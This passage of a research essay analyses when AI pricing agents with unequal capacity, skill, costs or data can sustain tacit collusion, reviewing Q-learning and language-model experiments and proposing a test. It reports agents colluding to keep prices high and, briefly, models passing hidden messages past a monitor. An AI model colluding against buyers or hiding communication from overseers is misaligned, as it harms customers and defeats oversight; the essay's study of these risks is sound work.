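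If the smaller agent can also use the extra jobs for a surprise undercut, it could sell 80 instead of 33.3. That raises δ* to 0.78 if the agents keep their old shares. If they switch to an equal split, δ* is 0.50, the same as for any two agents with fixed capacities of 80. The same 40 jobs can therefore make collusion much easier or somewhat harder, depending on when they become available and whether the agents adjust their shares.

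Renting lowers δ* less when the extra jobs arrive late. If they arrive one period after the price war begins, δ* at unchanged shares is 0.46 instead of 0.33. With a delay of three periods it is 0.56, and with twelve it is 0.66, almost as high as without renting.

If agents watch one another's prices continuously, a period might last only a few minutes, and chips that took months to arrive would come thousands of periods too late to affect δ*. But with periods that short, δ would normally be close enough to 1 to exceed every threshold in the table. The delay then matters only if something else lowers δ substantially, such as a high chance that the owners will soon replace the agents.

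The example also assumes that the smaller agent can add capacity at the moment it sets its price. If it had to rent the capacity openly beforehand, it would choose not to, because under competition it earns 30 without the extra capacity and 20 with it. Its threat to expand would then not be believable on its own. A rental charge also weakens the threat. If capacity for each extra job cost 0.5, the smaller agent would lose money on those jobs at any price below 0.5. The larger agent could charge just under 0.5, still sell at least 60 jobs and earn about 30 or more.

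If every agent could rent any amount of capacity at any time, how much each one owned would no longer matter. Each could serve the whole market, and δ* for two agents would be 0.50.

### Can agents really expand that fast?

An AI agent's capacity depends partly on what its owner rents. An owner who pays a provider for each use of a hosted model can start more copies of the agent without buying hardware, as long as the provider has spare computing power and allows it. Sharp and colleagues note that hosted access spares users the cost of infrastructure but may make them depend on the provider. A small user may therefore be able to expand almost immediately, while a developer that wants to serve many more customers has to obtain more chips.

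Chips were scarce in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April that chips for rent on demand had sold out, and that customers had already booked all the capacity coming online until August or September. Most of the market used contracts of six months or more. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, established suppliers were demanding multi-year contracts with larger down payments.

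In such a market, an agent that wants extra capacity for a price war has to secure it in advance and hold it as a threat, much like the firms that build more than they intend to use. At $2.35 an hour, keeping one H100 idle for a year costs about $20,600. The owner could also use the chip to undercut, so the favourable case in the table, where extra capacity arrives only after a defection, would not apply.

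Some renters may be finding it easier to get servers. In December 2026, brokers described AI start-ups that were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. This suggests that a member of a collusive arrangement might sometimes find capacity at short notice, but the article doesn't indicate how much.

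The owner of the rented capacity also matters. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents some of its computing power to Anthropic and Google, which also develop models. If the smaller agent in the example had to rent the capacity for its 40 jobs from the larger one, the larger agent could refuse or withdraw it as soon as a price war began, leaving the smaller agent with no more power to punish than before.

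### Skill

Skill affects how agents fare against each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Some employees were represented by Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, and others by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. When the same item sold more than once in parallel versions of the market, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for it on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

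Yet the employees rated deals made by the two models as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after Anthropic accounted for the fact that people who gave that instruction also set higher asking prices.

This advantage is different from capacity. A better bargainer gets more from each deal, but the experiment doesn't show that it can serve more customers or do more damage in a price war. Skill also may not add up across agents the way the smaller members' capacities do in the model. Sharp and colleagues cite work in which several weaker agents outperformed one stronger agent, particularly when they used different models or tools, but the benefit of adding agents fell sharply when they were alike.

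Skill behaves more like capacity when it determines which jobs an agent can do. Suppose the stronger of two agents can do all 100 jobs in a market and the weaker can do only the 40 easiest. The stronger agent keeps the other 60 jobs no matter how many copies of the weaker agent its owner runs. If each agent charges a single price for all jobs, the two are equivalent to firms with capacities of 100 and 40, and δ* is 100/140, or about 0.71.

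But agents may be able to quote a separate price for each job. The stronger agent would then charge the full price for the 60 hard jobs even during a price war, and the two would collude only over the 40 easy ones. Either agent could do all 40, so δ* would be 0.50. A large gap in skill would therefore make collusion on the easy jobs no harder than it is between equals.

Skill can also help agents collude in a way that capacity cannot. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which language models tried to pass hidden messages while an equally capable monitor watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time and the weaker GPT-3.5 18 per cent. Agents that can communicate unnoticed may find it easier to agree on unequal shares.

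An owner can quickly change an agent's skill by switching to a better model, if the owner can afford one and the provider offers it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses a proposal to issue credentials so that agents deal only with others of similar ability. This is meant to protect weaker agents, which early evidence suggests lose predictably in negotiations. If skill worked like scarce capacity, a rule that also sorted competing sellers by ability could make collusion easier within each group. But skill may not work that way. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that language models of different sizes colluded nearly as well as models of equal size, though they took longer.

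### Tools, customers, money and data

Many agents are useful only if they can reach outside systems, such as a booking service, a payment network or a company's records. Sharp and colleagues call the firms that control these connections gatekeepers, because their rules can widen or narrow what an agent can do. A connection doesn't run out as it serves more customers, but it limits which customers an agent can reach. If the rivals of the largest agent can reach only 40 of 100 customers, the largest agent keeps the other 60 in a price war, just as if its rivals had only 40 units of capacity.

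A gatekeeper can therefore change how easily agents collude without taking part in the market itself. If it opened its platform to the smaller agents, they could do more harm to a large agent that cheats, but they could also take more customers if they cheated. As with rented capacity, the result depends on whether the smaller agents can first use their new access to punish or to cheat.

Money works most like capacity when agents buy rather than sell. In Project Deal, each agent began with $100 to spend. If a group of agents agreed not to outbid one another, each agent's budget would limit how much it could buy by breaking the agreement. Money matters less directly for sellers, who can use it to rent computing power and to cover losses if a price war pushes prices below the cost of doing the work. In the model of Compte and colleagues, production costs nothing, so no firm loses money in a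 price war.

Data is the weakest candidate, because using it for one customer leaves just as much for the next. Data can make an agent better at its work or help the agent tell a secret price cut from a fall in demand. Sharp and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a dominant firm's data improves its agents, which attract more users and produce more data. The loop could make cartel members more unequal over time, but it doesn't directly limit how much any of them could sell in the short run.

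### Where the comparison fails

Agents may be able to punish one another without producing anything. Suppose the two agents with capacities of 80 and 40 also provide each other with a service worth 10 a period to the recipient, and both end this trade for good after a defection. The larger agent would then lose 16.7 a period instead of 6.7, and the smaller 13.3 instead of 3.3. If their shares stay the same, δ* falls from 0.67 to 0.44, although neither agent's capacity has increased. An agent could also report a defector to a platform or a competition authority. Reporting requires evidence rather than output, so even the smallest member can do it, although the member may expose itself as well.

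Experiments have tested this kind of punishment in public-goods games played by language models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents choose each round whether to join a group that allows sanctions. Members of that group receive extra points for rewards and punishments, and each unit of either uses one point. This budget limits how much an agent can punish but doesn't change what it could gain by free-riding, whereas capacity affects both.

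Agents may also fail to respond to punishment. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested the Qwen 2.5 family of language models in a ten-round public-goods game modelled on one that people had played. Costly sanctions, which raise cooperation among people, didn't raise it at any model size, and the agents almost never retaliated from one round to the next. They cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but when the instructions announced which round was the last, they didn't defect in it. Teo concludes that they recognised the type of game without working out what followed from its rules. The paper is a working draft, and more capable models may behave differently. But if agents behave this way, a stronger threat won't deter them, and a δ* calculated from their capacities will predict little of what they do.

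The largest agent may also be able to leave, since a general-purpose agent might move to a different market. If the agent with 80 units could earn 62 a period by leaving, no punishment could push its profit below that. At its proportional share, it would then need a δ of at least 0.74 instead of 0.67 to keep colluding. If it could earn 66.7 elsewhere, no threat would deter it from cheating. An outside use for spare capacity that is always available leaves the threshold at 0.67, because it raises the agent's profit during collusion as well as during a price war.

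Hammond and colleagues mention that more capable agents may be better at binding themselves to a course of action. This could help where a large member would rather not fight a price war against a small one. If the agents with 80 and 40 units could commit to holding any cheater to its guaranteed profit, they could collude at a δ of 0.50, the same as two equal firms. But agents that could bind themselves this firmly might instead commit not to undercut, and then they would need no punishment.

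Agents built on the same model might not need the power to punish. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the other to choose as it does. It would then cooperate even in a single encounter, because if it defected, it would expect the other to defect too. Two such agents could keep prices high without the threat of a price war, however unequal their computing power.

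## What happens when unequal AI agents compete repeatedly?

AI agents can end up charging high prices for two reasons. They may have learned that a price cut sets off a price war, as in the theory, or they may never have discovered that a price cut would be profitable. How hard the agents can punish one another should matter only in the first case. Prices alone don't show which case applies, but researchers can force one agent to cut its price and check whether its rivals respond and whether the cut is profitable. They can also run the agents without memory of past prices, which makes punishment impossible.

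### Language models with unequal patience, data and size

In the experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, language models set prices for two sellers, each with a unit cost of 1 and unlimited capacity. A seller that charged slightly more than its rival lost some of its buyers but not all. Competition in a single period would lead to a price of 1.47, while a monopolist would charge 1.92. The models weren't given the demand function and had to infer how demand worked from up to 100 periods of past prices, sales and profits. Most sellers used a freely available version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters.

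The researchers set each seller's patience through its instructions, using a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 for patient sellers and zero for short-sighted ones. Each run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Pair of sellers | Average price | Rise above the competitive price | Share of the gap between competitive and monopoly prices |
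|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 73% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 32% |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 23% |
| Both patient, one on a model with 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% | 67% |

None of these inequalities is much like unequal capacity, because every seller could serve any number of buyers. They also change more than the gap between the two sellers. For example, making one seller short-sighted lowers the pair's average patience. The resulting price of 1.62 is close to 1.64, the midpoint between the price when both sellers were patient and the price when both were short-sighted. Inequality itself may therefore have had little effect, as in the earlier experiment on people with unequal power to punish. The same comparison isn't possible for data or model size, because no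 pair had both sellers at a disadvantage.

Punishment can't explain why the price stayed at 1.62 with a short-sighted seller. By the deviation test, a seller in this market needs a δ of about 0.39 to keep to the monopoly price. A patient seller easily meets that threshold, but no threat of a future loss can deter a seller with a δ of zero, so the price should have fallen to 1.47. Price leadership explains it better. If the short-sighted seller always responds to its rival's last price with whatever earns it most today, the patient seller does best by holding its price at about 1.64, and the short-sighted seller would then charge about 1.55. In the one run the paper describes in detail, the patient seller charged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60.

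There was even less sign of punishment when the sellers had unequal data. In the run described, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices kept its own price at 1.60 throughout. The better-informed seller tried a higher price, got no response, and then undercut its rival, settling at 1.55. The other seller could have raised its profit by about 3 per cent by cutting its price to 1.51, but it didn't. Prices stayed above the competitive level partly because that seller failed to compete.

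The result for model size is relevant to whether greater capability has the same effect as greater capacity. Pairing a large model with a smaller one lowered the price by only about 1 per cent, but the pair took 458 periods on average to settle, compared with 195 for two large models. The researchers suggest that the large model acted as a leader. In one run it changed its price 48 times in the first 344 periods, while the small model changed its price 83 times before it began to follow. The large model then charged 1.75 and the small model 1.80, which gave the large model about 15 per cent more profit. Here the stronger seller got more of the collusive profit without making collusion fail, but the experiment does not show that it was harder to punish. The slow start might also come from the small model itself, since two small models might have been just as slow.

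The researchers repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs for each pair. The average price fell from 2.31 for two patient sellers to 2.00 when the sellers differed in patience and 2.09 when they differed in data. The researchers conclude from this that both kinds of inequality again weakened collusion. Measured by profit, though, these unequal sellers colluded better than the equal ones, because 2.31 is well above the monopoly price. If both sellers charge 2.31, each earns about 0.24 per period, hardly more than the 0.22 they would earn by competing. At 2.00 each earns about 0.33, close to the most that two equal sellers can earn.

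GPT-5-mini also set prices too low when it had no reason to collude. Two short-sighted sellers charged 1.05, barely above cost, although each would have earned more by charging more. A simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered patient sellers' price from 2.31 to 1.04, even though it didn't change what a seller could gain by undercutting or lose in a price war.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that because language models are opaque, prices and other outcomes are the only feasible way to diagnose collusion. Its evidence about motives comes from the text that the models produced while choosing prices, which often mentioned avoiding price wars. But researchers could force one seller to cut its price and record how the other responds, without knowing how either model works.

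The same experiments also tested three, four and five equal sellers. The paper reports price rises of 36, 11 and 3 per cent respectively, but measures them against the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls to 1.37, 1.33 and 1.31 under the paper's own demand formula, so the rises are about 46, 23 and 15 per cent. The three sellers charged 2.00, the monopoly price for three. Without capacity limits, the theory predicts that a third seller makes collusion harder, so it doesn't explain why three did better than two.

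### Unequal costs

*The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025) tests cost differences more systematically. It simulates two firms run by Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. The firms chose quantities, and the price was 91 minus their total output. In the first market, both firms had a cost of 19 per unit. Across six further markets, one firm's cost fell in steps to 1 while the other's rose to 37, which kept total competitive output at 48 units. Martin and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each market.

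Output stayed around 40 units, rising slightly as costs became more unequal, so buyers paid roughly 50 instead of the competitive 43. With equal costs, the firms together earned about 1,275, compared with 1,152 under competition and a maximum of 1,296. In the most unequal market, they earned about 1,800, the same as under competition, compared with a maximum of 2,025.

Martin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that unequal firms may be more prone to collusion when algorithms make the decisions. They compare the firms' output with the amount that would maximise joint profit. With very unequal costs, maximising joint profit would require the inefficient firm to close and the efficient one to produce 45 units, more than the two algorithms produced together. But the firms gained less from colluding as their costs diverged, even though inequality did little to lower the price.

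Unequal costs, like unequal capacities, let one firm guarantee itself a larger profit. In the most unequal market, the efficient firm can guarantee itself a profit of 506 however much its rival produces, compared with 182 when costs are equal. The inefficient firm's guaranteed profit falls to 20. But unequal costs also make firms disagree about the best price, which unequal capacities do not.

The algorithms divided profit roughly in proportion to these guaranteed profits. If they had followed that rule exactly in the most unequal market, the efficient firm would have earned about 1,750 and the other about 70, compared with 1,764 and 36 under competition. The efficient firm would then earn slightly more under competition, so only a punishment harsher than a return to competition could keep it colluding. The same rule would be a poor choice for firms with unequal capacities, which can collude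 more easily if they divide sales in proportion to capacity.

Martin and colleagues also tested whether the algorithms punished deviations. When they removed the algorithms' memory of the previous period, profits fell close to the competitive level in every market. They then restored the memory, forced one firm to make its most profitable deviation, and followed both firms for 40 periods. In more than 60 per cent of simulations, neither firm could gain by deviating. The deviation would have been profitable if the rival had ignored the extra output, so the rival must have responded. In the remaining simulations, at least one firm had a profitable deviation that it did not make. Punishment was too weak in these simulations, yet output was about half a unit lower than where punishment worked, so prices were slightly higher.

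Two algorithms that learn together for a long time can adapt to each other in ways that wouldn't work against an unfamiliar opponent. To remove this advantage, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents to set prices, then matched agents from different pairs for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. They also treated the choice of agent as a game, in which each owner picks a type of trained agent, based on how much it colluded in training, and decides how fast it keeps learning. They looked for combinations where neither owner would want to switch.

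Collusion lasted when both firms had a cost of 1. One combination of agents obtained about 70 per cent of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, and another obtained about half. When one firm's cost was 0.8, collusion did not last. The owner of the low-cost firm always chose an agent that had colluded little in training, because that firm had more to gain by undercutting. Luo and colleagues contrast this with a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which two Q-learning agents obtained 75.9 per cent of the extra profit from collusion although one firm's cost was twice the other's. Those agents had identical settings, and no owner could replace one with a more competitive agent.

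Inequality may not explain the whole change. When both firms had a cost of 0.8, both owners also chose agents that had colluded little in the only combination where each owner settled on a single type. But in another combination, owners mixed types, picking collusive ones more than three quarters of the time.

Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the trained pairs relied on credible threats. This may be consistent with the finding that deviations are often unprofitable, because a program may respond to every price cut with a price war even when the war hurts its owner more than ignoring the cut would. Economists wouldn't call that threat credible, but it still deters undercutting as long as the owner keeps the program in place. This matters when capacities are unequal because a large firm is often unwilling to start a price war against a small one. An agent that punishes automatically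 would start one anyway, although its owner might eventually replace it.

Luo and colleagues also tested language models, but only with equal costs, four possible prices and 50 rounds. Most GPT-5-mini agents behaved as though a price cut ruled out any return to high prices, but some returned to them after a long spell of competition. Without a history of earlier games or advice on strategy, GPT-5-mini usually competed, unlike the patient sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, which ran on the same model. The smaller GPT-5-nano mostly went straight to the competitive price whatever its opponent did, so a smaller model does not always follow its opponent's lead.

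### Unequal stock

*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the capacity model. Two simulated airlines sold seats on similar flights over 20 periods. Each had 8,800 seats, or 440 per period, and would sell 365 per period at the monopoly price, so both had some spare capacity. The limit on seats raised the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.69 but left the monopoly price at 1.92.

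Friedrich and colleagues used two neural-network learning methods. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the future profit from each possible price, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probability of choosing each price. On a scale where 0 is competitive profits and 1 is monopoly profits, pairs of DQN agents reached 0.23 and pairs of PPO agents reached 0.43.

In one additional test, Friedrich and colleagues cut one PPO agent's stock to 400 seats per period and left the other's at 440. The score rose only from 0.43 to 0.44, and the agent with fewer seats charged a higher price. The agents' capacities are unequal in the sense of Compte and colleagues, but only slightly, since the larger agent has 52 per cent of the total instead of 50. If their formula applied to this market, this difference would raise the critical discount factor, δ*, only from 0.50 to 0.52. The test therefore can't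 distinguish a theory in which inequality hurts collusion from one in which it has no effect.

It is also unclear whether punishment kept prices high. Friedrich and colleagues forced price cuts only on agents with equal stocks. When a DQN agent had to cut its price, its rival responded slightly and both soon returned to their usual prices. The response was just strong enough to remove the gain from the cut, so the agent that cut its price broke even over the 20 periods, while its rival lost 0.2 per cent of its profit. PPO agents, the kind used in the test with unequal stocks, did not seem to punish strongly.

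The design limited punishment in any case. The agents chose from 15 prices, the lowest of which was only slightly below the competitive price and far above the cost of 1, so they could punish by returning to competitive prices but not by pricing far below them. They also knew when sales would end. In theory, neither agent has a reason to keep its price high in the last period, so neither can credibly threaten to punish a price cut in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. But DQN agents learned to cut their prices only near the end.

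The high prices also depended on how the agents trained. When PPO agents faced the same incentives but learned from many parallel copies of the market, they quickly moved to competitive prices and stayed there.

The agents competed more when both had smaller stocks. This agrees with the earlier result that extra capacity can help firms collude when demand falls gradually, because they can punish one another harder. Friedrich and colleagues explain it differently. Smaller stocks bring the competitive price closer to the monopoly price. The agents always choose from 15 prices around that range, so the steps between prices shrink and coordination becomes harder to learn. Part of the effect may therefore come from the spacing of the available prices rather than from weaker punishment.

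### A test with unequal capacities

According to Martin and colleagues, Abada and Lambin (2023) also included agents with unequal capacities to store electricity, but only to check their main results, and did not vary the inequality systematically. A better test would put AI agents in the four markets that Fonseca and Normann used with people, so that the results could be compared.

The next table shows what each agent would gain by undercutting a price of 100 and the most it would lose in each period of punishment. Both are percentages of its collusive profit and assume that shares stay proportional to capacity.

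| Capacities | Gain from undercutting | Largest loss under punishment | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134, 134, 134 | 34% | 68% | 0.33 |
| 160, 134, 108 | 34% | 51% | 0.40 |
| 201, 201 | 34% | 34% | 0.50 |
| 268, 134 | 34% | 17% | 0.67 |

The temptation to undercut is the same in all four markets, so any difference that the theory can explain must come from punishment. Once prices had settled, the researchers would force one agent to undercut for a single period and record every agent's prices and profits until prices settled again. They would compare these with an identical run without the forced cut. If the rivals did nothing, the high price would not depend on punishment, and the theory would give no reason to expect capacity to matter. If the rivals responded, the deviating agent should lose a smaller share of its profit in the market with capacities of 268 and 134 units than in the one with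 201 each.

A forced price cut would test different things depending on which agent made it. If the agent with 134 units undercuts, the response shows whether the agent with 268 gives up profit on its large volume to punish a small rival. If the larger agent undercuts, the response shows how much damage the smaller one can do. Runs in which the agents had no memory of past prices would show how much of the price rise remains when punishment is impossible.

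The researchers would also have to choose the discount factor (δ) carefully. In the experiment with people, δ was high enough for collusion in all four markets, so the theory could only rank them. At a δ of 0.45, both markets with three agents pass the deviation test, but neither market with two agents can pass it under any arrangement. People charged more in markets with two firms, so at this δ the theory predicts the opposite of what the human results suggest.

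Setting δ to 0.6 would isolate the effect of inequality between two agents. At that value, two agents with 201 units each could collude, but agents with 268 and 134 units could not if they divided sales in proportion to capacity. The unequal pair could still collude if the larger agent served about 207 of the 300 buyers in normal periods and sold its full 268 units during a one-period price war at a price of 39. Sales records from the price wars would show whether the agents had found such an arrangement.

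Such an experiment needn't take much computing time. Runs of the full 1,000 periods in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* took two to three days, but Fonseca and Normann's participants played for only about 30 periods, and Luo and colleagues found that language models stopped changing their strategies after about 30 rounds. The agents should first play with a δ of zero, to check that they can compete when they have no reason to collude. Researchers can't assume that they can, since GPT-5-mini charged 1.05 in a market where competition leads to a price of 1.47.
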